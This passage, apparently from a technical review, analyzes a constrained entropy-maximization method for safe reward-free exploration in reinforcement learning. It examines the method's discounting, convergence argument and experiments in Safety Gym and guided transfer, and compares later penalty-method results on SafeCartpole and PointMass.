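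The update rule printed in both the paper and the dissertation adds the gradient of the loss to the parameters. This would lower the entropy and raise the cost, so the gradient must be subtracted instead. The software presumably does this, since costs fell in the experiments. Yang and Spaan also take the entropy gradient from the MEPOL theorem, including its differentiation error. The error is harmless if the software computes the gradient by automatic differentiation.

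The surrogate comes from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), which introduced a widely used algorithm of the same name. The surrogate keeps the old policy's state visits fixed and changes only the action probabilities, so it ignores that a new policy reaches different states. The approximation is accurate for small changes to the policy. *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche et al., 2020) bounds the error in terms of how much the action probabilities change.

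CEM, however, limits the change in the state distribution, which can be small even when the action probabilities change a lot. In the four rooms, the robot that draws a new room at every step and the lazy robot that nearly always stays put have the same long-run state distribution but very different action probabilities. The divergence limit alone therefore does not keep the surrogate accurate. The cap of 30 steps and the small policy step size, $10^{-4}$ or $10^{-5}$, probably do more to keep it accurate.

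### Discounted costs for the policy, real costs for the multiplier

The multiplier responds to the undiscounted cost, but the policy gradient uses discounted advantages. Yang and Spaan discount the advantages because gradients of the full cost are noisy in long episodes. Without discounting, each action would get credit or blame for everything in the remaining hundreds of steps, most of which it did not influence. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (2015) also uses discounting to reduce variance in an undiscounted problem, which introduces some bias.

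Theorem 1 of Yang and Spaan is meant to justify the substitution. Let $g(\theta)$ be the expected total cost minus $b$, and suppose $\theta^*$ and $\mu^*$ satisfy the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) conditions, the standard first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. If a strictly increasing function $h(g(\theta))$ replaces $g(\theta)$ in the policy's loss, $\theta^*$ still satisfies the conditions, with the multiplier $\mu^*/h'(0)$. The converse also holds.

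Yang's dissertation gives the proof. If $\mu^*=0$, the constraint has no effect and neither does the replacement. Otherwise the policy uses the whole budget, so $g(\theta^*)=0$. The entropy gradient at $\theta^*$ equals $\mu^*\nabla g$, and by the chain rule

$$\nabla h(g(\theta^*))=h'(0)\,\nabla g(\theta^*).$$

Dividing the multiplier by $h'(0)$ therefore restores the balance between entropy and cost. The proof also needs $h'(0)>0$, which fails for some strictly increasing functions, such as $h(x)=x^3$. Because the problem is nonconvex in $\theta$, a policy that satisfies the KKT conditions may not be optimal.

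The theorem helps CEM only if discounted cost increases with undiscounted cost, at least approximately. To show that it does, the dissertation treats the expected cost per step as a constant $\bar c$. The undiscounted total is then $T\bar c$ and the discounted total is about $\bar c/(1-\gamma)$, so the first is about $T(1-\gamma)$ times the second. With $T=500$ and $\gamma=0.99$ this factor is 5, and rescaling the multiplier compensates for it.

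Yang and Spaan state the condition for this approximation as $T\gg1/(1-\gamma)$, and their episodes are 3 to 12 times as long as $1/(1-\gamma)=100$. Long episodes ensure that the discount weights add up to almost $1/(1-\gamma)$, but the cost can still vary over time. In BasicNav, the first 100 steps are 8% of the episode but have 63% of the discount weight. The approximation is therefore least accurate when the robot starts far from the hazards and takes a long time to reach them, which can easily happen when episodes begin in only a few states.

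### A hazard at step 500

Suppose the robot first meets a hazard at step 500 and incurs a cost of 1. The discounted cost from the start state weights this by $0.99^{500}\approx0.0066$. A robot that meets the same hazard at the first step has the same undiscounted cost but about 150 times the discounted cost. No increasing function can turn one measure into the other, so Theorem 1 does not apply.

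The loss that CEM actually uses is better than this comparison suggests. It averages advantages over all visited states with equal weight, so it also includes the states just before the hazard. Nota (2022), in *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods*, derives an identity that explains why this helps. For costs, it is

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t\ge0}c_t\Big]=\mathbb E\big[V^c(s_0)\big]+(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\mathbb E\big[V^c(s_t)\big].$$

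The expected cost at step $t$ is the expected value of $V^c(s_t)-\gamma V^c(s_{t+1})$. The sum over the episode is the full value of the first state plus a fraction $1-\gamma$ of the value of each later state. For the hazard at step 500, the start state contributes 0.0066 and the later states 0.9934, which together equal the true cost of 1.

However, the policy update does not follow the gradient of this whole expression. It accounts for how the policy changes the values $V^c$ but leaves out how the policy changes which states the robot visits. As a result, an action's share of the blame for the hazard depends on how long before the hazard the robot takes it:

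| Steps between action and hazard | Weight of the hazard |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.37 |
| 200 | 0.13 |
| 500 | 0.0066 |

Averaging over visited states fixes most of the problem if the robot can still turn away ten steps before the hazard. It does not help if the robot commits itself at the start, for instance by entering a one-way corridor, because the robot then has no choices left and later advantages are zero.

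The multiplier can partly compensate. If the true cost stays over budget, $\mu$ keeps rising until even a weight of 0.0066 changes the early decision. But $\mu$ would then be about 150 times too large for hazards that the robot can avoid at the last moment, and the robot would stay away from them more than the budget requires.

The multiplier can also make things worse. Suppose the robot must choose between two one-way corridors at the start of a 1,000-step episode. The first has one hazardous step, right at the start, and the second is hazardous for the last 500 steps. Their discounted costs are 1 and 0.65, so the policy gradient for cost steers the robot towards the second corridor. The undiscounted cost there is 500, far over a budget of 50, so $\mu$ rises and pushes the robot even harder towards the second corridor, and this can continue indefinitely.

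Nota and Thomas (2019), in *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, construct a similar example with rewards. The agent can have a reward of 1 immediately or 2 later, and the update converges to the policy with the lowest undiscounted return. They also prove that this kind of update need not be the gradient of any function. In another example, it converges to the policy with the worst discounted and undiscounted returns.

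The entropy term in CEM's loss does not discount delayed effects. Each importance weight is the product of the probability ratios for all the steps that led to a state, so an action at step 0 gets full credit for a new room that the robot reaches at step 500. The cost term is discounted, so the same action gets less than 1% of the blame for a hazard in that room. CEM could treat coverage and cost alike by using the same weights for cost, since $T\sum_i w_i c_i$ estimates the new policy's undiscounted cost, but the estimate would be noisier.

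How much this matters depends on how long the effects of an action last. *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011) shows that a discounted estimate of the gradient of long-run average reward is close to the true gradient if $1/(1-\gamma)$ exceeds the mixing time, which is roughly how long the current state keeps influencing later ones. In the companion paper, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2011), the bias is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by $1-\gamma$. At $\gamma=0.99$, this product is 0.1 for a mixing time of 10 steps and 5 for a mixing time of 500. A corridor with no way back is an extreme case because the effect of the robot's choice never fades.

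Nota proves that the error in the gradient is at most proportional to $1-\gamma$, and that slowly raising $\gamma$ towards 1 during training removes this error in the limit. CEM keeps $\gamma$ fixed. $\gamma$ would have to be about 0.9986 for a hazard 500 steps away to keep half its weight.

There are good practical reasons to use a lower discount factor. Zhang and colleagues trained simulated robots with factors from 0.95 to 1 and measured the undiscounted reward. The best factor was always below 1, and a factor of 1 usually reduced performance. Lower variance partly explained this, but their further tests suggest that a neural network also learns discounted values more easily. These were reward tasks, so the results do not show that discounting is harmless for a cost limit. In Yang's test on BasicNav, changing $\gamma$ from 0.1 to 0.99 made little difference to CEM. The robot can probably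 avoid the hazard there by changing course shortly before reaching it, so the test does not cover the harder case, where the robot must act much earlier.

An advantage of CEM is that it always adjusts the multiplier according to the real cost. Theorem 1 does not show that training settles, but if it settles at a finite $\mu$ and the cost estimates are accurate, the final policy must be within budget whatever the discount factor. Discounting can then affect only how well that policy explores.

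### The borrowed convergence result

To show that CEM converges, Yang and Spaan rely on a theorem from *Density Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Qin, Chen and Fan, 2021). The algorithm in that paper maximizes an ordinary reward while limiting how often the agent visits each state, for example to prevent congestion at electric-car charging stations. It keeps a separate multiplier for every state. In each round, it trains a policy on the reward adjusted by these multipliers, estimates the state density and raises the multipliers where the density is too high.

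In a simulated delivery network, this update was much faster than a random search over multipliers at finding policies that met the constraints. With 10 service points and the loosest limits, it took 1.35 seconds, compared with 164 seconds for the search. With 100 points and the strictest limits, it took 154 seconds, while the search found no solution within 600 seconds. These results support learning the multipliers, but the objective was linear and the algorithm solved for a new policy in every round.

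The theorem allows for imperfect policies. Suppose the objective, written as a minimization, is strongly convex in the density with modulus $m$ (a lower bound on its curvature), and each round's policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best Lagrangian value at the current multiplier. The policy's density is then at most $\sqrt{2\varepsilon/m}$ from the best density, which limits the error in the measured excess. While the true excess is large compared with this error, each update improves the dual function, which is the best Lagrangian value as a function of the multiplier. For CEM, this means $\mu$ ends up within $\psi\sqrt{\varepsilon/m}$ of an optimal value, and the dual function within $\xi\varepsilon/m^2$ of its optimum.

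The constants $\psi$ and $\xi$ are unknown, so the bounds give no numerical guarantee. Even with a good policy, $m=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$ nats allow a density error of 0.14, more than the entire 10% budget in the four rooms. The theorem also does not directly bound the final policy's entropy or cost. Under its assumptions, strong convexity would give a bound on the policy's density, but CEM does not satisfy those assumptions in general.

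The conference paper says that negative entropy is convex but not necessarily strongly convex, whereas the dissertation says that it is strongly convex. With finitely many states, the dissertation is right if entropy is treated as a function of the state distribution, and the modulus is at least 1. The same is true of state-action entropy as a function of $d(s,a)$. In a continuous space, the curvature at density $x$ is $1/x$, which approaches zero as $x$ grows, so there is no positive modulus unless the density has an upper limit. Yang and Spaan suggest adding a term to enforce strong convexity, but CEM's loss contains no such term.

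CEM assumes that **costs depend only on states**, so the cost can be written as a function of the state density. This is reasonable for a hazardous area but not for a battery, since energy use depends on how hard the car accelerates. Using the density of state-action pairs would remove the restriction. The undiscounted cost is then exactly linear, equal to $T\langle c,d\rangle$ for the average occupancy measure $d$ over the episode. The discounted version is only approximately linear, again because it treats the cost per step as constant.

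The analysis assumes that CEM finds a policy within a small $\varepsilon$ of the best one in every round. CEM takes at most 30 gradient steps per epoch from the previous policy, and the analysis does not show that this is enough for a neural network, since the loss is nonconvex in the parameters. The assumption becomes more plausible late in training, when the multiplier changes slowly and the policy has had many epochs to approach the optimum. Ying and colleagues use hidden convexity to prove a result of this kind for their primal-dual method, but Yang and Spaan do not prove one for CEM.

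The theorem requires a multiplier step of at most $m$. This condition suits the problem of Qin and colleagues, where the constraints apply directly to the density, but a cost constraint multiplies the density by the cost and the number of steps. The condition therefore does not guarantee that CEM converges. In the four rooms with $T=500$, a step of 0.1 satisfies it because $m$ is at least 1, but each update then changes the multiplier by 50 times the excess share of room 4. Even with perfect policies, the updates never converge when this factor is above about 22. CEM uses a step of 0.01 in this example, which gives a factor of 5, and the updates converge.

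Wolf and colleagues classify CEM as a heuristic without global convergence guarantees, even for problems small enough to store in a table. That classification seems right given these gaps.

### One policy for every time step

CEM searches over stationary policies, whose state distributions over a fixed horizon need not form a convex set, as the three-state chain showed. The best policy within budget therefore may not maximize the Lagrangian at any value of $\mu$, and alternating between policy and multiplier updates may not find it. Qin and colleagues avoid this problem by using discounted densities over an infinite horizon.

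The departure from convexity should be small when episodes are much longer than the mixing time, because the average distribution is then close to the long-run distribution, but it can be large when the robot needs most of the episode to cross the building.

A simple remedy is to give the policy network the current time step as an extra input, while still measuring entropy over the original state variables. Zhang and colleagues add the time to the state in their experiments because every episode has a fixed time limit. In CEM, this would make the set of possible state distributions convex, provided the policy network is flexible enough. It would also let the value network's estimates depend on how many steps remain. Without the time, the value network gives the same estimate for a robot near the stairwell whether it has 400 steps left in which to incur costs or only 5.

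## What the CEM experiments show

The convergence argument for CEM has gaps, so the evidence for the algorithm comes mainly from experiments. Yang and Spaan first compared CEM with three other methods for exploring five simulated environments without a reward. They then used some of the resulting policies to guide a new agent learning a specific task.

### Five environments

With costs of 0 or 1 per step, each budget limits the average number of unsafe steps per episode.

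| Environment | State variables | What is unsafe | Budget per episode | Share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | 2 | Entering a hazard in the middle of a plane | 10 of 1,200 steps | 0.8% |
| MountainCar | 2 | Driving too far to the left | 0.5 of 400 steps | 0.1% |
| CartPole | 4 | Moving the cart out of a permitted region | 5 of 300 steps | 1.7% |
| PointGoal | 36 | Entering one of eight hazards | 25 of 500 steps | 5% |
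| CarButton | 56 | Entering a hazard, touching a moving object or pressing a wrong button | 25 of 500 steps | 5% |

The experiments add a cost limit to two standard control problems, MountainCar and CartPole. In MountainCar, the engine is too weak to climb the right-hand hill directly, so the car has to roll left to gather speed. The cost limit restricts how far left it can go.

PointGoal and CarButton come from Safety Gym. In PointGoal, a simple robot moves across a floor with hazards, a goal and a vase. Yang and Spaan describe the vase as something to avoid, but in the settings in Yang's dissertation, only the hazards have a cost. CarButton has a more complex robot, three buttons, three hazards and three moving objects called gremlins. In both tasks, Yang and Spaan allow unsafe steps at twice the usual Safety Gym rate of 25 in 1,000, which *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and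 Log-Barrier Optimization* (2024) uses.

The Safety Gym robots have a lidar sensor that measures how close each type of object is in each of eight directions. They do not observe their own position. In PointGoal, 24 of the 36 state variables are lidar readings for the goal, the hazards and the vase, and the other 12 come from other sensors on the robot. State entropy in these two environments is therefore the entropy of sensor readings, which is only indirectly related to how evenly the robot covers the floor.

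### Three baselines

MEPOL has no cost limit and used the same settings as CEM except those for cost, so its results give a rough idea of how much coverage is possible when safety does not matter.

The other two baselines are versions of SAC-λ, which adds a cost limit to soft actor-critic. SAC-λ trains one neural network to predict future reward and another to predict future cost. The policy maximizes predicted reward plus policy entropy, minus a multiplier times predicted cost. The multiplier rises when the predicted cost is over budget.

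The reward in SAC-λ-RF is always zero, so the method maximizes only policy entropy. It is therefore in effect a random walk that avoids hazards, and it covers little ground for the same reason as the coin-tossing robot in the corridor.

SAC-λ-IR adds a novelty bonus,

$$r(s)=\ln\big(\lVert s-s_{k\text{-NN}}\rVert+1\big),$$

where $s_{k\text{-NN}}$ is the $k$-th nearest neighbour of $s$ among the sampled states. The bonus is high in sparsely visited regions and resembles the pseudo-reward of the k-NN entropy estimate. This makes SAC-λ-IR a fairer competitor, since it also pursues state entropy to some extent.

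The comparison with SAC-λ still changes several things at once. In the three simpler environments, the SAC-λ networks had two layers of 32 units, while CEM's policy networks had two layers of 300. SAC-λ's weight on policy entropy was 0.2 in all five environments, although the right value can vary a lot between problems. These settings could partly explain any poor exploration by SAC-λ. Adding MEPOL with a fixed cost penalty as a baseline would have shown how much CEM gains from learning the multiplier.

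### Entropy and cost

Each method ran ten times in each environment with different random seeds. MEPOL explored well in every environment but exceeded the cost limit. Both versions of SAC-λ had final costs within the limit. Their entropy rose substantially in MountainCar and CartPole, but they explored poorly in BasicNav, PointGoal and CarButton. SAC-λ-IR generally reached higher entropy than SAC-λ-RF. Only CEM combined high entropy with a final cost within the limit in all five environments.

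Yang and Spaan report these results as curves over training, with no table of final values. The ranges of the axes in the dissertation's plots give a sense of scale:

| Environment | Entropy axis (nats) | Range per state variable (nats) | Top of cost axis | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BasicNav | −1.5 to 1.5 | 1.50 | 400 | 10 |
| MountainCar | −4.5 to −2 | 1.25 | 20 | 0.5 |
| CartPole | −2 to 4 | 1.50 | 200 | 5 |
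| PointGoal | −25 to 0 | 0.69 | 200 | 25 |
| CarButton | −30 to 0 | 0.54 | 100 | 25 |

The entropy differences look largest in the Safety Gym environments mainly because the states there have more variables. The full height of the PointGoal plot corresponds to doubling the spread of each of 36 variables, while the full height of the BasicNav plot corresponds to multiplying the spread of each of two variables by about 4.5.

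For the three simpler environments, Yang and Spaan also show heat maps of how often the trained policies visit different states. MEPOL covers both the safe and unsafe areas, while CEM covers the safe area well. The SAC-λ policies leave much of the safe area unvisited, especially in BasicNav and CartPole. The CartPole map shows only two of the four state variables, the cart's position and the pole's angle.

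### Costs during training

CEM's final policies stayed within the cost budget, but its early ones exceeded it. The clearest evidence is in the plots from Yang's tests of different CEM settings in BasicNav. These plots contain only CEM runs, and several of their cost axes extend to 300 or more unsafe steps per episode, compared with a budget of 10.

CEM raises its multiplier only after a batch goes over budget, and in BasicNav a batch that averages 100 steps over budget raises it by just 0.1. If the first 20 batches averaged 100 unsafe steps per episode, they would contain as many unsafe steps as the budget allows for all 200 batches of training.

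These violations do no harm if the agent explores in a simulator or laboratory, as Yang and Spaan intend. The results give little reason to expect that an agent could learn safely on a real power network. *Safe Exploration Using Bayesian World Models and Log-Barrier Optimization* describes a Safety Gym method that is safe during learning, but its final performance is slightly worse than one baseline's on one task.

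Average costs also hide whether violations are prolonged or occasional. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* criticizes the usual safety metrics for not making this distinction and proposes a metric that does.

The same problem affects the final results, since a policy can meet the budget on average and still far exceed it in a few episodes. The shaded bands in the plots do not rule this out because they show the standard deviation between training runs, not between episodes. Some of the ten runs may also exceed the limit even if their average is within it.

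Yang acknowledges that the safety definition is risk-neutral. Other chapters of the dissertation develop methods that limit the average cost of the worst episodes, and Yang suggests updating the exploration policy's multiplier with that measure instead. The experiments do not include this version.

### Does higher entropy mean better coverage?

CEM and MEPOL are trained to maximize the k-NN entropy estimate and are scored with the same estimate, so they could score well by exploiting its errors. Yang and Spaan offer the heat maps rather than a separate grid measurement like that of Mutti and colleagues. The heat maps are convincing for BasicNav, where the two state variables are the robot's position.

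There are no heat maps for PointGoal and CarButton, where the estimate is hardest to trust. The settings for both environments specify the number of objects but not their positions, so the simulator presumably draws a new layout for each episode. It does this in a similar environment that Yang and colleagues used, which has the same robot type, eight hazards and a vase.

Random layouts make the entropy estimate harder to interpret. Two episodes with different layouts produce different lidar readings even if the robot takes the same path. This worsens the problem of correlated samples, because a state's nearest neighbours are even more likely to come from the same episode. Random layouts are also hard to reconcile with Yang and Spaan's remark that maximizing entropy is meaningless when episodes can start in any state.

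The costs in PointGoal give another reason for caution. The objects lie within a square with sides of 3 units, and the eight hazards, each with a radius of 0.2, cover at most 11% of it. A robot that spread its time evenly over this square would take at most about 56 unsafe steps per episode, yet the cost axis runs to 200. If any of the curves comes close to that, the policy spends far more time in hazards than it would if it covered the floor evenly. This may be because an object's direction changes fastest when the robot is close to it, so moving near hazards produces varied readings.

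A simple check would be to record the robot's position from the simulator and count how many parts of the floor it visits. Yang acknowledges that treating all state variables equally may miss what matters for a task, and suggests measuring entropy in a learned space with fewer dimensions.

The choice of $k$ adds to the uncertainty. Yang and Spaan tuned it by hand until the estimator performed reasonably. To address concerns about sensitivity, the dissertation compares values of 25, 50, 75 and 100 in BasicNav and finds little difference. But the other four environments use $k=4$, well below the tested range, and correlated samples cause the most trouble when $k$ is small. The test therefore supports the choice of 50 in BasicNav but provides little evidence about the other results.

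The remaining sensitivity tests also use only BasicNav. The agent took longer to learn to explore with 400-step episodes than with longer ones, but longer episodes made it harder to stay within the cost budget. That difficulty is to be expected if the budget stayed at 10, since 10 unsafe steps are 2.5% of a 400-step episode but only 0.6% of a 1,600-step one. A loose limit on policy changes sometimes caused a sudden loss of entropy, while a tight one slowed the reduction in cost without affecting the final policy.

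### How much coverage does the limit cost?

The entropy gap between MEPOL and CEM has two possible sources. A cost limit reduces the highest entropy any policy can reach, and CEM may also fall short of that maximum. Yang and Spaan did not compute this maximum, so their results do not show how much each source contributes.

A lower bound on the first source needs only the share of time that an unconstrained optimum spends in hazards. Call this share $x$, and let $y=b/T$ be the share that the budget allows. If $d_0$ is the best occupancy measure without a limit, concavity gives

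$$H(d)\le H(d_0)-\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_0)$$

for every other possible $d$. Sorting the states into just two groups, hazardous and safe, cannot increase the divergence. When $x>y$, every policy within budget therefore loses at least

$$y\ln\frac{y}{x}+(1-y)\ln\frac{1-y}{1-x}.$$

In the four rooms, $x=0.25$ and $y=0.1$ give 0.072 nats, which is the difference between 1.386 and 1.314. The bound is exact there because the robot can move freely between rooms. It can be too low when hazards block the way to safe areas, and it is approximate for CEM because of the fixed horizon.

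In PointGoal, the bound is 0.09 nats if the unconstrained optimum spends 20% of its time in hazards, and 0.33 nats if it spends 40%, the top of the cost axis. Both are tiny compared with the 25 nats that the entropy axis spans. If CEM's entropy is several nats below MEPOL's, the reduced time in hazards cannot explain the gap by itself. Either the hazards also restrict where the robot can go, or CEM has not found the best policy within budget.

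BasicNav would be a good place to find out which. It has only two state variables, so a researcher could divide the plane into cells, estimate the transition probabilities and solve the convex program with a standard solver. Comparing the solution with CEM's policy on the same grid would show how far CEM's entropy falls below the optimum, which Yang and Spaan's convergence result cannot show.

### Using an exploration policy as a guide

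The second kind of test uses SaGui (short for "safe guide"), Yang and colleagues' framework for learning a task without exceeding the cost limit. The exploration policy serves as the guide for a new policy, the student, which learns the task. The guide influences the student in two ways.

First, the student receives a bonus for acting like the guide. Apart from the usual policy-entropy term, its reward becomes

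$$r'(s,a)=r(s,a)+\mu\,\ln\frac{\pi_{\text{guide}}(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{student}}(a|s)},$$

where $\mu$ is the multiplier on the student's cost. Suppose the guide would take an action with probability 0.8 and the student with probability 0.2. Taking it then earns the student an extra $\mu\ln4\approx1.39\mu$. An action that the guide would almost never take earns a penalty. When the student is over budget, $\mu$ rises and the student imitates the guide more closely. As it becomes safe, $\mu$ falls and the student can concentrate on the task.

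Second, the guide acts as a recovery policy. In each episode, the student controls the robot until the first unsafe step, and then the guide takes over for the rest of the episode. With costs of 0 or 1, the student can cause at most one unsafe step per episode, and any others happen under the guide's control. The student learns from the whole episode, with weights that correct for the guide choosing some of the actions.

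Safety during learning therefore depends on what the guide does when it takes over in a hazard. Yang and colleagues trained their guides to keep the predicted cost within budget from a wide variety of recorded states. CEM limits only the average cost of whole episodes from the usual starting states, so a CEM policy could meet that limit and still be slow to leave a hazard.

Yang and colleagues first tested SaGui with a simpler guide, which maximized policy entropy plus a bonus for the distance moved at each step. They used three Safety Gym navigation tasks with budgets of 5, 8 and 25 unsafe steps in 1,000. SaGui stayed within the limit throughout training on all three. The only other method to do so had access to an expert that already knew the task. Two standard safe-learning algorithms exceeded the limit early in training, and starting them from a pre-trained exploration policy did not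 make them safer. A policy that explores safely can become unsafe when it starts to learn a task, which is why SaGui keeps the guide separate.

In further tests on the simplest task, learning was safe when only the guide collected data, but the student did not end up with a good safe policy. When only the student collected data, it eventually performed about as well as with full SaGui but exceeded the limit early in training. Keeping the weight of the imitation bonus constant, or reducing it on a schedule, slowed learning.

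These results assume that the guide's training environment has the same safety-relevant dynamics and costs as the real task. Yang and colleagues prove that, under these conditions, a safe guide remains safe if the new budget is at least as large as the old one. They acknowledge that the guide may not provide useful safety information if the costs or the robot's paths change.

### The transfer results

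Yang and Spaan tested guides trained with CEM, MEPOL and SAC-λ-RF in PointGoal and CarButton, alongside an agent that learned from scratch. The agents now received the reward for reaching the goal or pressing the right button.

| Guide | Recovery by the guide | Reward | Cost during learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | On | High quickly | Within the limit |
| MEPOL | Off | High quickly | No clear improvement over learning from scratch |
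| SAC-λ-RF | On | Lower than when learning from scratch | Very safe |

The comparison between CEM and SAC-λ-RF is the most informative because both guides used the full framework. Both kept learning safe, but only the CEM guide helped the student earn a high reward quickly. An overly cautious guide can hold the student back because it takes over after the first unsafe step and then explores very little. This is good evidence that CEM's policies are useful in the Safety Gym environments, even if their entropy scores are hard to interpret.

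The comparison with MEPOL is less clear because Yang and Spaan switched off the recovery mechanism for that guide. The conference paper gives fairness as the reason, and the dissertation explains that the unsafe guide would otherwise have made the results worse. Switching it off was sensible, since a policy that ignores hazards should not be handed control, but the two students now differ in both their guide and their use of recovery.

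The missing recovery mechanism alone could explain much of the difference. In the earlier tests, a student with a safe guide but no recovery performed well and broke the limit early, as happened with the MEPOL guide. Running the CEM guide without recovery would show how much of the safety comes from the guide's behaviour and how much from letting it take over.

The experiments also lack a comparison with the distance-bonus guide from the earlier SaGui tests, which had already helped students learn safely in an environment much like PointGoal and is easier to train than CEM. The results therefore show that good exploration helps, but not that maximizing state entropy is better than a simple bonus for movement.

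The two tasks are also somewhat easier in this test than a truly unknown task would be, because CEM's state includes lidar readings for the goal, although the reward is zero during exploration. Maximizing entropy favors variety in these readings, which encourages the policy to move towards and away from the goal. The guides in the earlier SaGui tests did not observe the goal. A stricter test would remove the goal readings from CEM's observations too, or use a later task that involves a different object.

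Finally, the comparison with learning from scratch leaves out the steps used to train the guide. CEM used 5 million steps per environment (500 batches of 20 episodes, with 500 steps per episode). Yang and colleagues reply that a guide can serve many later tasks, so its training becomes negligible when spread over enough of them. This is a fair argument for a robot with many jobs in the same building, but each environment in this test had only one later task.

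Yang reports choosing the two environments because they are the most complex, and leaves transfer in the other three to future work. Adding BasicNav would be useful because its heat map would let readers connect a guide's coverage directly to the student's progress.

### Replication and later work

A literature search found no independent replication of these experiments and no later paper that uses CEM as a baseline. Wolf and colleagues cite CEM but did not test it. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) applies constrained entropy maximization to teams of agents, which is a different setting.

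A newer method than MEPOL also exists for exploration without a cost limit. *SEMDICE* (Lee, Sun and Abbeel, 2025) can learn from data collected by any policy, and it reached higher state entropy than the baselines in its experiments. Comparing CEM with a stronger unconstrained method could reveal a larger gap between CEM and the best possible coverage.

Other researchers have since worked on preparing for safe learning before the task begins. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (2025) uses exploration without a reward to generate the example data that a safe learner needs. This data would otherwise have to come from a controller or demonstrations designed for the task. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) uses existing policies to keep an agent within its limits while it learns, much as SaGui uses its guide.

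## Later experiments in continuous control

Other researchers have tested different ways of combining entropy with constraints in continuous environments. The most detailed single-agent results are for PGP, the penalty method of Wolf and colleagues.

### Swinging up a pole on a short track

In SafeCartpole, a cart moves along a track and carries a hinged pole that starts out hanging straight down. The four state variables are the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent gets no reward for raising the pole, but a hanging pole covers few angles and speeds, so the agent must swing it up to reach high entropy. This requires moving the cart back and forth, but the cart's position is supposed to stay between −2 and 2. The cost of each step is the cart's distance outside this range.

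An episode lasts 10 simulated seconds, or 1,000 steps. Wolf and colleagues list 3,000 training iterations of 16,384 steps each, about 49 million steps. In each iteration, they fit a mixture of 16 Gaussians to the visited states and use it to compute the pseudo-reward. Their baseline is a tuned version of the primal-dual method of Ying and colleagues. It uses the same policy network, density model, amount of data and number of random seeds as their own method, so the two are better matched than CEM and SAC-λ were.

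Each method ran with five seeds. The table gives the share of checkpoints that passed each of two tests in the final 500 epochs:

| Test | PGP | Tuned primal-dual |
|---|---|---|
| Violation at most 0.01 | 94.49% | 53.33% |
| Swing-up held for more than 60 steps | 86.11% | 41.64% |

PGP did better on both tests, so its better safety did not come from exploring less. Only 5.51% of its checkpoints failed the first test and 13.89% failed the second, which means at least 80.6% passed both. For the primal-dual method, at most 41.64% passed both.

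The swing-up test is useful because it does not depend on the density model that PGP uses in training. It is not very demanding, though, since 60 steps are only 0.6 seconds of a 10-second episode. It shows only that the pole reached the top and stayed there briefly, not how evenly the agent covered the other angles and speeds. As in the grid world, the roughly 2,500 checkpoints per method come from only five runs, so they provide much less evidence than the same number of independent runs would.

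Snapshots from one training run show that the agent first learned to swing the pole up. It then used the symmetry between left and right to reach more states, and finally used the track almost up to the limit, which shortened the swing-up.

Discounting probably explains why a fast swing-up is beneficial. Wolf and colleagues use $\gamma=0.99$ and 100 steps per second, so the first second of an episode has 63% of the total weight. If the swing-up takes two seconds, the rest of the episode has only 13%.

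The same discounting weakens the safety test. A cart that stays within the limits for five seconds and then spends the remaining five one unit outside them has a discounted cost of only 0.0065. If the evaluation uses the discounted cost from the constraint, this cart would pass the 0.01 test even with a budget of zero. The final policy that Wolf and colleagues show does stay within the limits, but an undiscounted limit like CEM's would better suit a track with a hard end.

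### Different penalty coefficients

Wolf and colleagues also tried four values of the penalty coefficient $\beta$. The entropy varied widely between seeds, and at one value of $\beta$ it was 825.82 ± 211.10. With five seeds and this much variation, the average entropies at two values of $\beta$ would have to differ by about 300, over a third of the mean, to be distinguishable from random variation. The test is therefore too small to show that entropy does not depend on $\beta$, although the grid-world results suggest that it does not.

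The penalty has a stronger effect in SafeCartpole than in the grid world. At $\beta=200$, one of the values tested, exceeding the cost budget by 0.01 lowers the pseudo-reward by $2\times200\times0.01=4$ nats for each unit of distance outside the limits, compared with 0.005 nats for a hole in the grid world. SafeCartpole is therefore a better test of whether the penalty itself keeps the agent within its budget.

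### What the entropy figure measures

The value 826 is far too large to be the average entropy of a state-action pair in this environment. The settings appear to cap the standard deviation of each Gaussian at $e^2\approx7.4$ in every coordinate. A mixture of 16 such Gaussians in four dimensions has an entropy of at most 16.4 nats, and an action between −1 and 1 adds at most 0.7.

The figure is most likely a total over the steps of an episode. If every step counts equally, dividing by 1,000 gives an average of 0.83 nats. If the total is discounted, the weights add up to about 100, and the average is 8.3 nats. One standard deviation between seeds is 0.21 nats in the first case, which corresponds to covering a volume about 1.2 times as large, and 2.1 nats in the second, which corresponds to a volume about 8 times as large.

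PGP's total would not be comparable with CEM's entropy even if it were converted to an average. PGP estimates the discounted entropy of states and actions with a density model, while CEM estimates the undiscounted entropy of states alone from distances between neighbouring states.

Like SafeCartpole, CEM's CartPole task has four state variables and a limit on the cart's position. But a fair comparison of their results would require running both policies in the same simulator and scoring their states with the same estimator.

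### Staying close to a reference policy

Wolf and colleagues' second continuous test uses PointMass, in which the agent moves a point around a square. They first trained a reference policy with soft actor-critic to reach the centre. PGP then maximized entropy while keeping its occupancy measure $d$ close to that of the reference policy, $d_{\text{ref}}$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(d\,\|\,d_{\text{ref}})=\sum_{s,a}d(s,a)\ln\frac{d(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}\le R.$$

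This constraint is convex in $d$, but it is not a cost budget. With a budget, the slope with respect to $d(s,a)$ is the fixed cost $c(s,a)$. Here it is $1+\ln\frac{d(s,a)}{d_{\text{ref}}(s,a)}$, so a visit becomes more expensive the more often the agent has already made it. Writing out the logarithm gives an equivalent form,

$$\langle-\ln d_{\text{ref}},\,d\rangle\le R+H(d),$$

where $H$ is the state-action entropy. This looks like a budget with a high cost wherever the reference policy seldom goes, except that the limit rises with the agent's own entropy.

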